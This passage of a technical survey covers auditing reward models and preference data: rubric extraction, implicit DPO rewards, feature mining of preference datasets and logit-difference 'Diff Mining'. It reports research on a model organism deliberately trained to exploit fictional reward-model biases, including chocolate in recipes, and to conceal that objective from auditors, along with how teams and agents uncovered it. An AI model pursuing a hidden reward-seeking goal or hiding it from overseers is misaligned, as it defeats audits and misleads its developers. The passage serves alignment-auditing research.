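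Whether the two accuracy figures support the explanation depends on which labels they were measured against. Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model for the main results, but they don't say which labels they used for this comparison. There are three possibilities.

If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, one set of rubrics was trained on the reward model's choices and the other wasn't, so an advantage for the first set is unsurprising. If each figure measures agreement with the kind of label used in training, the gap may exist because people are harder to predict than a reward model. Suppose people agree with the reward model on 75% of pairs, and a rubric agrees with it on 76%. If the rubric's disagreements with the reward model are unrelated to people's, the rubric agrees with people on 0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 63% of pairs. The same rubric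 could therefore score 76% on one test and 63% on the other.

Only the third possibility, in which both figures measure agreement with people, would show that training on the reward model's labels gives a better description of what people prefer. But 76% would then be a remarkably good result for a written rubric. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted lists of principles from three preference datasets, and a language model that followed the lists matched about 65% of the held-out labels. That is close to ARGO's 64%, so the second possibility looks more likely, though the datasets differ.

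The smoothing also makes it harder to learn about the labellers. A reward model can average away real disagreement between people along with careless clicks, and it may add leanings from its base model, as Christian and colleagues found. A rubric trained on the reward model's labels is the right summary for auditing that model, but not necessarily for describing the preference data.

### Preferences that a rubric can miss

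A rubric with 76% accuracy disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of the pairs. It could also omit a rare preference without scoring much lower. If the preference decides one pair in 200, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the rubric writer has little incentive to include it.

Reward models do have preferences of this kind. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched a leading Skywork reward model for biases on 20 topics. A language model proposed biases, and others rewrote replies to add or remove each one while changing as little else as possible. The reward model favoured bulleted or numbered lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mix of prompts. On questions about political opinions, it favoured replies with three spaces between words.

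The most serious finding came from questions about events that never happened. Adding invented details to the reply raised its reward by 2.5 on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, preferred the invented details only 16% of the time. A general rubric might rank accuracy highly because it usually matters, and fail to show that the reward model favours fabrication on this topic.

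Sodhi and colleagues recognise that one rubric per domain can be too coarse and propose adding criteria that depend on the prompt. This would help only if the training pairs included prompts to which those criteria apply. Wang and colleagues found that their search worked best when a feature appeared in some replies but not others, and it found biases on only 7 of the 20 topics. Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured the styles of particular language models and were biased by the order of answers, and neither is an obvious criterion for a rubric.

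### Different rubrics with the same accuracy

Two rubrics can each agree with the reward model on 76 of 100 pairs and still agree with each other on only 52, if the 24 errors each makes fall on different pairs. Even a rubric that agrees with the reward model on every available pair may not identify what the model rewards. If the more flattering reply in each pair is always the longer one, "prefer flattery" and "prefer length" will lead to the same choices.

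Clifford and colleagues found real examples of the problem. They built on *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a method in which a language model proposes principles from preference labels, tests them, and keeps those that best reproduce the labels. Different ways of finding principles produced lists that were about equally accurate but differed considerably in meaning.

The same list of principles can also lead to different decisions depending on how it is applied. When a language model applied the principles as a whole, it agreed with a majority vote over the individual principles on only 73% of pairs. Refining the principles raised this to 78%. Results for single principles varied between language models. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model judged the pair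 twice. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a list of principles together with the judge that applies it.

ARGO's early rubrics for Population B had detailed rules for capping scores, and later ones assigned percentages to the criteria. The most accurate rubrics, from the end of training, dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues treat this as a simplification that generalises better, but it also moves part of the decision from the text to the judge. Someone reading the final rubric learns which criteria matter but may not learn how the judge resolves a conflict between accuracy and politeness, which is what an auditor looking for flattery most needs to know. Applying the same rubric with several different judges would show how much the rubric's accuracy depends on the original judge.

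Changing a reply and rescoring it gives stronger evidence about causes than agreement does. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name the behaviours that made one reply score higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its reward if the explanation is right, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it.

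In He and colleagues' best result on one reward model, the explanations predicted the model's original choice 92% of the time, but only 48% of them passed both tests. Some of the others may have failed because of clumsy rewriting, not because they were wrong. The 92% was also easier to achieve because the explainer had access to which reply scored higher when it wrote the explanation. ARGO's accuracy on held-back data is a fairer measure of prediction, but it would still be worth running He and colleagues' tests on each criterion in an ARGO rubric.

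### Does editing the rubric change the assistant?

Because the rubric is readable, a developer could try to fix the assistant by deleting the line about accepting the user's premise and training again. Sodhi and colleagues didn't try this. They say it is unclear whether developers can edit a rubric precisely, and whether such edits would improve the assistant without causing new problems.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, have since tried it with a different kind of rubric. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each reply on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. They estimated the weights from rankings by three open models following the constitution. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although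 the constitution discourages it.

Gaebler and colleagues then made the weight on sycophancy increasingly negative, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the models on those replies. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties led to smaller differences between the two ratings. The effect appeared in all three models and extended to a kind of text left out of training.

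This is good evidence that editing a written reward can change an assistant. It is weaker evidence for editing ARGO's rubrics, because the weighted sum was the whole reward, while an ARGO rubric only approximates a reward model. Training an assistant on the edited rubric would lose whatever the rubric had failed to capture from the original reward model, including preferences worth keeping. Choosing from a fixed set of replies also gives the assistant less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the rubric than reinforcement learning does. A later section discusses whether an assistant learns what any reward model favours.

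In another experiment, they added gender bias to the labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the assistant, while the rubric-based ones passed on much less of it, because none of their criteria could specify which gender should benefit. This is an advantage in training, but someone who used the same criteria to summarise a biased reward model would miss the bias for the same reason. ARGO lets the rubric writer invent its own criteria, so its rubrics could in principle describe such a bias, if the rubric writer proposed a criterion for it and that criterion improved agreement enough.

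### Running ARGO on an implicit reward

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO only to explicit reward models, but none of its four steps requires one. ARGO needs a probability p for each pair, and an auditor who has the assistant and the correct reference model can compute p by applying the logistic function to the implicit reward margin. The rubric writer and the judge could then work as before.

A wrong value of β would give ARGO the wrong probabilities to match, even though it leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. In the first section's DPO example, an auditor who assumed that β was 1 instead of 0.1 would set p at 0.97 instead of 0.59, and ARGO would search for a rubric that brought the judge's probability close to 1. If β is unknown, the auditor could reward the rubric writer for matching choices instead of probabilities, but would lose information about how strong the preferences are.

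Wording is a harder problem. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward can change a great deal when a reply says the same thing in different words. A rubric describes replies in terms such as accuracy and tone, so it can't reproduce differences that depend on particular tokens. The auditor could reduce the problem by rewording both replies several times and averaging the margins. For the four versions of the flattering and correcting replies considered earlier, the average margin is 0.085 and p falls to 0.52. That would give ARGO almost no basis for putting flattery in the rubric, which is the right result if training promoted only one phrase. The auditor should also train some rubrics on randomly shuffled margins, to measure how much agreement the rubric writer can achieve when the margins have no pattern to describe.

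Like the implicit reward, the rubric would leave out any flattery that the reference model had already learned. To capture that flattery, the auditor could run ARGO again on the assistant's own log-probabilities, but the resulting rubric might mostly describe short and common replies.

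## Auditing the preference data when there is no reward model

When a developer trains an assistant with DPO, the preference pairs may be the only written record of what training rewarded. The pairs are a fixed set of texts, unlike the replies an auditor might score with an implicit reward. An auditor can therefore search all of them and may find a pattern nobody suspected, even before training.

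### What open releases include

Ai2 has two families of open assistants. Tülu starts from other companies' base models, and OLMo starts from Ai2's own. The table compares a recent member of each.

| Item | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Yes | Yes | Search the labels for patterns, or train a stand-in reward model |
| Reference checkpoint, before DPO | Yes | Yes | Compute the implicit reward, together with the next item |
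| Checkpoint after DPO | Yes | Yes | Sample replies before later stages change them |
| Final assistant | Yes | Yes | Sample the replies that users get |
| Reward model | Yes | None listed | Score replies and study the features behind the scores |

Ai2's Hugging Face page for the reward model, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B RM*, lists the same reward model for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints from before and after DPO for two older assistants, Tülu 2 and Zephyr 7B β.

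The right reference checkpoint depends on the order of the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows changes through the released checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model. In Apertus, reinforcement learning comes between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the right reference for its preference pairs is the checkpoint saved after reinforcement learning.

The preference pairs also don't account for everything that shaped the final Olmo 3 assistant. *Olmo 3* reports that in the last stage of training, a language model (Qwen3 32B) scores replies to general chat prompts, which make up about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts for the Instruct version. Ai2 published the scoring instructions, so an auditor can use the same model and instructions to score replies that flatter the user and replies that correct them.

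### Labels without human labellers

The preferences in these datasets often come from another language model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how Ai2 built the preference pairs for OLMo 2. Twenty outside models and early versions of OLMo 2 generated replies, and GPT-4o rated each reply for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The reply with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

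Averaging can hide the reason for a label. Suppose GPT-4o scores the flattering reply about prices at 5, 2, 4 and 5 on the four scales, and the correcting reply at 3, 5, 5 and 2. The flattering reply wins by an average of 4.0 to 3.75, even though the judge scored it lower for truthfulness. Someone who had only the final label couldn't tell whether the judge had failed to detect the mistake.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) removed the judge, which had cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3. A small model writes every preferred reply and an even smaller one writes every rejected reply, on the assumption that the larger model's reply is usually better. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred reply and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The label records which model wrote the reply, so any habit that distinguishes the two models can look like a preference.

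Length was one such habit. Before filtering, the preferred reply was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of these pairs, and the figure for GPT-judged pairs was similar. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. This made the DPO-trained assistant's replies substantially shorter but lowered its scores on some mathematics tests, which is direct evidence that editing a pattern in the pairs can change an assistant.

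### Describing how two replies differ

An auditor can check for a length preference by counting words, but has to suspect one first. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding patterns without specifying them in advance. It distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two replies in each pair differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which reply the labeller chose.

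If both replies in every pair correct the user's mistakes, the labels can't reveal a preference for flattery, however much the labellers like being flattered. If a tenth of the pairs instead contain one reply that flatters and one that corrects, the labels on those pairs can reveal a preference for either.

To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For replies A and B, they compute

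d = e(A) − e(B)

and train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct d from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Unlike the autoencoders in the earlier section, this one allows negative features. A feature for emojis is positive when A has more of them, negative when B does, and zero when the replies don't differ in that respect.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if those judgements correlate significantly with the feature's activity. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions pass.

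The labels enter only in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ( a + b·z + c·ℓ )

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The regression estimates a, b and c. If b is 0.4, raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by 1.49, which turns a 50% chance into 60%. Including ℓ keeps the effect of longer replies from being counted as an effect of the feature.

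The regression finds correlations, so a feature may predict choices without having caused them. This matters less here because an assistant can also learn from correlations.

### How much 32 features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same pairs. They measured AUC, the probability that a pair in which A won gets a higher prediction than a pair in which B won. Guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. The 67% is relative to the reward model, so it doesn't mean that the features explain 67% of people's choices.

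These averages cover five of the seven datasets, leaving out PKU-SafeRLHF and Tülu 3. The share varied widely between datasets. It was 93% for LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, but only 30% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

Two checks support the descriptions. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 predictive features. The median rating was "interpretable" for all 47 and "helpful" for 41.

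The method is poorly suited to detecting some kinds of flattery. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The embedding also includes only the reply, so "You're right" looks much the same whether the user is right or wrong. Adding the prompt hardly improved prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF it raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. As with the "You're right" feature in reward models, an auditor should analyse prompts that contain mistakes separately from those that don't.

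### What the labels favoured

The table gives one feature from each dataset, with the estimated change in win rate after accounting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
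| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

The LMArena result is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues read the pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the reply that did not refuse. A separate feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, lowered the win rate by 14 points, and the effect remained after the researchers removed pairs containing an explicit refusal.

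The sustainability result probably reflects the Community Alignment annotators' dislike of irrelevant advice. In the published examples, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event and one reply recommends renting clothes to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main cause, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

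Preferences also differed between datasets. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them. A developer who mixes such datasets may train an assistant on contradictory signals about when to criticise.

For Tülu 3, an appendix lists a feature described as fulfilling, rather than refusing, requests that violate content guidelines. It occurs in 15% of pairs and has an estimated effect of +10 points. The feature matters because Ai2 trained a DPO assistant on this mixture. But GPT-5 wrote the description from a handful of examples, and some of the requests may be harmless ones that a cautious model refused unnecessarily. An auditor should read a larger sample of the pairs before concluding that the data reward harmful compliance.

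### Flipping the labels

To test whether the refusal feature mattered, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with no swaps to 46.2% with 1,000. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other subjects stayed within the original model's margin of error.

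The feature evidently identifies pairs that make a reward model prefer unsafe replies. But Movva and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected data, so the 37-point gain doesn't measure safer behaviour. Swapping a label, unlike deleting the pair, also adds evidence for the opposite preference. The users chose the unsafe reply, so the new label records the developer's judgement rather than theirs.

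Retraining an assistant is the more informative test, and open releases make it possible. *TurnWise* (2026) added its own multi-turn comparisons to the full set of Olmo 3 preference pairs, then reran the DPO stage from the released supervised checkpoint with the same settings. An auditor could instead swap the labels on suspicious pairs, retrain, and count how often the resulting assistant flatters users.

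Such a test should use more than one starting model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared assistants trained on Tülu 3's pairs with others trained on a curated mixture. The curated mixture raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.8 to 63.3 for a Llama-based assistant, but only from 54.5 to 58.0 for a Qwen-based one.

### Fitting a stand-in reward model

Lambert suggests training a reward model on an assistant's preference pairs, which would give the auditor a model to query. Tülu 3 already has one, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM*. Ai2 trained it from the same supervised checkpoint as the DPO assistant and, judging by its tag for the 8B preference mixture, on the same preference data.

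The Tülu 3 reward model's scores played no part in training the DPO assistant. An auditor can use the reward model to see what one model learned from the preference pairs, but the DPO assistant may have learned something else from them. By contrast, *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2 8B RM*, from Ai2's earlier Tülu 2.5 work, describes a reward model used in reinforcement learning, so its scores were part of an assistant's training.

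Suppose a reward model trained on the preference pairs scores flattery above correction by an average of 1.2 on 200 varied probes, which predicts that labellers would choose flattery 77% of the time. The implicit reward, computed from the checkpoints before and after DPO, gives an average margin of 0.1, or 52%. The pairs apparently contain a learnable preference for flattery, but DPO taught this assistant little of it, as measured by these probes. If the implicit reward had the larger margin instead, the auditor should suspect an effect of wording or of how often each kind of pair occurs.

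Because the scales may differ, comparing which probes get the largest margins is safer than comparing the margins themselves. The stand-in may also inherit preferences from its base model, as seen in the vocabulary searches.

For Olmo 3, an auditor would have to train a stand-in reward model, and high accuracy would be less reassuring than usual because the stand-in could rank most of the pairs correctly by learning to recognise Qwen3 32B's style. To test for this, the auditor could collect prompts that the small Qwen model answered correctly and Qwen3 32B didn't. If the stand-in still scored Qwen3 32B's replies higher, it would have learned to detect authorship, or something close to it, instead of quality.

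### From the pairs to the assistant

An auditor can't tell what an assistant has learned just by looking at the topics in its preference data. When Ai2 increased the share of coding prompts in an Olmo 3 experiment, performance on coding tests fell. The preferred replies alone don't indicate what training will do either. One development model had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies lowered the score to 64.5, whereas using DPO instead, with the same replies paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9.

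The same kind of pair can also affect two models very differently. Pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised the average score of an early Olmo 3 Instruct model from 51.9 to 57.6. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen3 models improved Qwen2 1.5B Instruct by only 0.2 points. The benchmarks differed, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but an auditor would have had little basis for predicting either gain from the pairs alone.

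Technical settings can also affect what DPO does to a model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. DPO converged, but the model became less accurate. The same recipe did not make a conventional model less accurate. When the developers turned off the mechanisms that balance work between the parts of the network, DPO improved the quality of replies and preserved reasoning.

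The pairs also can't show whether an assistant that flatters users learned the habit from them or inherited it from the reference model.

It is even harder to predict how the assistant will respond to prompts unlike those in the data. An assistant trained on Community Alignment could learn to avoid irrelevant advice or to avoid mentioning sustainability, and the pair about formal outfits fits both lessons. If a user asked how to heat a house with lower emissions, an assistant that had learned to avoid irrelevant advice would answer usefully, while one that had learned to avoid mentioning sustainability would be evasive. The auditor has to test the assistant on such prompts to find out which lesson it learned.

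## Finding planted preferences by comparing a model with its reference

An auditor can get ideas for new test prompts by running the assistant and its reference model over the same ordinary text and listing the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. To check whether such a list is useful, researchers need an assistant whose preferences they already know. Anthropic built one for an auditing game in 2025.

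### An assistant trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, and four human teams then tried to discover it. The objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, and not to reveal this.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it. The training has three stages:

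1. The model trains on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them, even when it is completely inappropriate, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
2. Further training teaches the model to act on the biases. The original game used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the replication used DPO. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six replies, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. They then paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest.
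3. The model learns to hide its objective. In the replication, Claude tried to make it confess, and DPO favoured the replies that gave nothing away.

In the second stage of the replication, a reply's score was the number of biases that could have applied to it and that it had in fact followed, as judged by a language model. The researchers kept five biases for testing and removed every example in which the judge thought one of them could apply. That left 46 for training. (The total at this stage is 51, not 52. The missing one may be a supposed penalty for admitting flaws in RLHF, which the third stage dealt with separately.)

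DPO made the model follow the test biases more often, although the pairs were not supposed to reward them. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone made the model follow them less often. The researchers suspect that the filter missed some examples in which a test bias could have applied but the reply ignored it. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to ignore the bias too. In a DPO pair, both replies would usually ignore it, so the contrast between them would not teach the model to do so, and the model could still learn the general lesson from their other differences. An auditor who searched the preference pairs might therefore find many of the 46 training biases without finding any of the five test biases that the model had also learned to follow.

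Not all the teams won the game, even after tens of researcher-hours, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). AI agents have since played it too. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were the key to winning. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

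Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" produced information about its biases in 11.4% of samples, but in the replication the rate was close to zero after the third stage. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active wherever the model applied a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and they weren't sure that finding it would have led a team to the objective.

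### Would inspecting a reward model have helped?

The 52 biases are fictional. Kocher and colleagues describe them as false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the replication didn't test any real reward model for them. A real one might share a few by coincidence. Wang and colleagues did find strange preferences in a leading Skywork reward model, but they were for things like redundant spaces and invented details. An auditor who gave an ordinary reward model two salad dressing recipes, one with chocolate, would have no particular reason to expect it to score the chocolate one higher.

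Inspecting the signal that trained the replication would have been much more useful, because the judge's instructions listed all the biases. An auditor who could only ask the judge for scores would first have had to think to test for a bias about chocolate.

Even the full list would not have established the objective, because a reward for chocolate and population figures could produce an assistant with 46 unrelated habits. The assistant's behaviour on the test biases suggests something more general. One of these is a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish replies. Suppose an auditor trained a stand-in reward model on the replication's preference pairs, starting from ordinary Llama. The stand-in would never have seen the documents about this bias, so it would have little reason to reward it. It could predict the labels on the pairs very well and still describe the assistant incompletely.

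### How Diff Mining works

Diff Mining compares the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, without using the training data or a reward model. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Kocher and colleagues use the logits as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and keep the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
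2. Run both models over the passages and record their logits at every position.
3. For each token v, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's: Δ(v) = ℓ_FT(v) − ℓ_B(v).
4. At each position, keep the 100 tokens with the largest differences.
5. Count how many times each token was kept across all the positions, and rank the tokens by that count.

The method compares the two models' next-word probabilities without generating text or considering which word actually comes next in the passage, so it can detect changes far too small to show up in samples. Suppose that in a passage about football, fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in a million to one in 100,000. Nobody reading the model's replies would notice, but a tenfold rise might well put the word among the 100 largest differences. If "chocolate" is among them in thousands of unrelated passages, counting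 how often each word appears there will reveal the change.

Kocher and colleagues found, on a single small model, that the method worked about equally well with any list of 100 or more tokens per position, at least ten positions per passage and a few hundred passages.

### Hiding the planted data among ordinary text

The main comparison is with an earlier method that examines internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of the original and fine-tuned models at a middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 passages. They averaged the difference at each position and translated it into tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", even though the passages were unrelated to cakes. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's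 activity made it write text similar to its training documents. An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the training loss, and the push then shows up on all text, whatever its topic.

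Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, with ordinary text mixed in at ratios from none to twice the amount of planted text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its list described the training better. This is probably because averaging internal activity works only if the signal is strong, while counting can detect small, consistent increases among unlikely tokens.

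This is a convincing result for one small model and one subject. It doesn't show whether the advantage would hold in ordinary preference training, where the pairs cover many subjects and none dominates. Kocher and colleagues also used only one of the earlier method's two ways of translating activity into tokens.

### What one pass found in the auditing game

Kocher and colleagues then ran Diff Mining on the replicated game model, which had also been trained to hide its objective. The table lists some of the tokens from the pass over English web text.

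| Raised token | Share of positions | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | No single bias, but all 52 concern AI |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| "1" | 12.7% | No clear match |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They favour chocolate in recipes |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | They favour giving a chemical element's atomic number |
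| "Hindi" | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi replies |
| "for" | 7.7% | No clear match |

Kocher and colleagues report that the tokens relate to at least a third of the 52 biases. Their published table matches tokens to only 13, a quarter, but they describe it as a selection. Either figure is impressive for a method that uses no prior information about the biases. With the default settings, a token chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary would appear in the top 100 at about 0.08% of positions, and "chocolate" appears about 160 times as often.

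But "for" is also far above chance, and more than a third of the 52 tokens in the full list are digits, placeholders or common words. Kocher and colleagues could pick out the meaningful ones because they knew which preferences had been planted. Someone who didn't know might guess that "chocolate" was important but would find it much harder to infer nullable types from "Kotlin". Nobody in this experiment used the list to try to win the game.

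The choice of text also affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, it found "color", "verde" and "violet", which match the test bias about colour words in Spanish. With mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matches a supposed preference for writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who suspects flattery could use the openings of replies to mistaken users instead of web pages, since a habit of agreeing with people may barely show in an article about football.

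### From logits to the implicit reward

Diff Mining ranks tokens by the same quantity that defines the implicit reward. Let s be the text so far. A model converts its logits into probabilities by

log π(v | s) = ℓ(v) − log Σ exp ℓ(u)

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. Writing this for both models and subtracting gives

Δ(v) = log[ π(v | s) / π_ref(v | s) ] + c(s)

The constant c(s), the difference between the two models' log-sums, is the same for every token at that position, so it doesn't affect which 100 tokens rank highest. Multiplying by β doesn't either, so ranking tokens by logit difference gives the same order as ranking them by implicit reward.

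Suppose a recipe can continue in only three ways:

| Next token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| sugar | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| chocolate | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.67 |

Both columns rank chocolate first, and every logit difference is 0.83 higher than the corresponding log-ratio. The logit for butter rose even though butter became less likely, so a positive logit difference doesn't mean fine-tuning made a token more likely.

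Counting avoids comparing differences across positions, since c(s) changes from one position to another. Another version from Kocher and colleagues uses the sizes of the differences to group tokens that tend to rise together. Adding 1 to all the fine-tuned model's logits at a position would increase every difference there without changing the model's behaviour, so log-ratios would be a safer input.

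The count also reduces the problem that led Christian and colleagues to use the mixture-weighted log-ratio, because an improbable token has to rise repeatedly to rank highly. It doesn't solve the problem completely, since the list for mathematics problems still includes code fragments such as "addCriterion".

### A token's log-ratio is an advantage

A reply's implicit reward is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) treats each term in this sum as the reward for that token, assuming that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its tokens' rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets the terms in a way that is more useful to an auditor.

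Let a be the next token, s′ the text after adding it, and r(s, a) any reward for that step. The value V(s) is the most that an assistant can expect to earn from s onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty:

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp( [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ] / β )

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and V is zero once the reply is finished. The best assistant chooses each token with probability

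π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( [ r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) ] / β )

and taking logarithms gives

β log[ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side, called the advantage, measures how much choosing this token improves the prospects. If a reward model scores only finished replies, r is zero for every token except the last, so the log-ratios for earlier tokens come entirely from changes in V.

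Suppose the user has made the mistake about prices, β is 1, and there are three possible replies. "You're right" has a reward of 2, while "You're mistaken" and "Prices fell" have a reward of 0. The reference model is equally likely to start with "You're" or "Prices". After "You're", it is equally likely to write "right" or "mistaken", and after "Prices", it always writes "fell". The value is 0.95 at the start, 1.43 after "You're" and 0 after "Prices".

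| Reply | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You're right | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| You're mistaken | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Prices fell | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

"You're" has a positive log-ratio because it keeps the flattering reply possible, even though it also begins a reply that gets no reward. If the reference model always wrote "right" after "You're", the log-ratio of "right" would be zero and "You're" would account for the whole increase. An auditor who read the log-ratios as rewards would then conclude that "right" didn't matter.

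The totals are still correct. Each equals the reply's reward minus the starting value of 0.95, which is the term β log Z(x) in the derivation of DPO. Only how each total is divided among the tokens is ambiguous, and more preference pairs can't resolve this. For any function Φ of the text so far that is zero at the end of a reply, the rewards r(s, a) and r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) produce the same choices between replies to a prompt and the same best assistant.

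Token log-ratios can still help locate a fault. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then put two mistakes into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at the false details and hardly anywhere else. Rafailov and colleagues tested only a few examples, qualitatively, and call for larger studies.

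The same theory helps explain why DPO often makes preferred replies less likely. If the reference model chooses the next token, the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. In the recipe example it is −0.13. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies before DPO. Those replies are then typical of what it writes, so their log-ratios should fall on average during DPO. This drop alone doesn't show that the model learned to disfavor those replies.

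In Diff Mining, a raised token is one that fine-tuning favours over the alternatives at that point in the text. The token may be desirable in itself or a common first step towards something else. The interpretation is even less certain on an ordinary web page, because no labeller compared continuations of that page.

### Preferences, topics and stages of training

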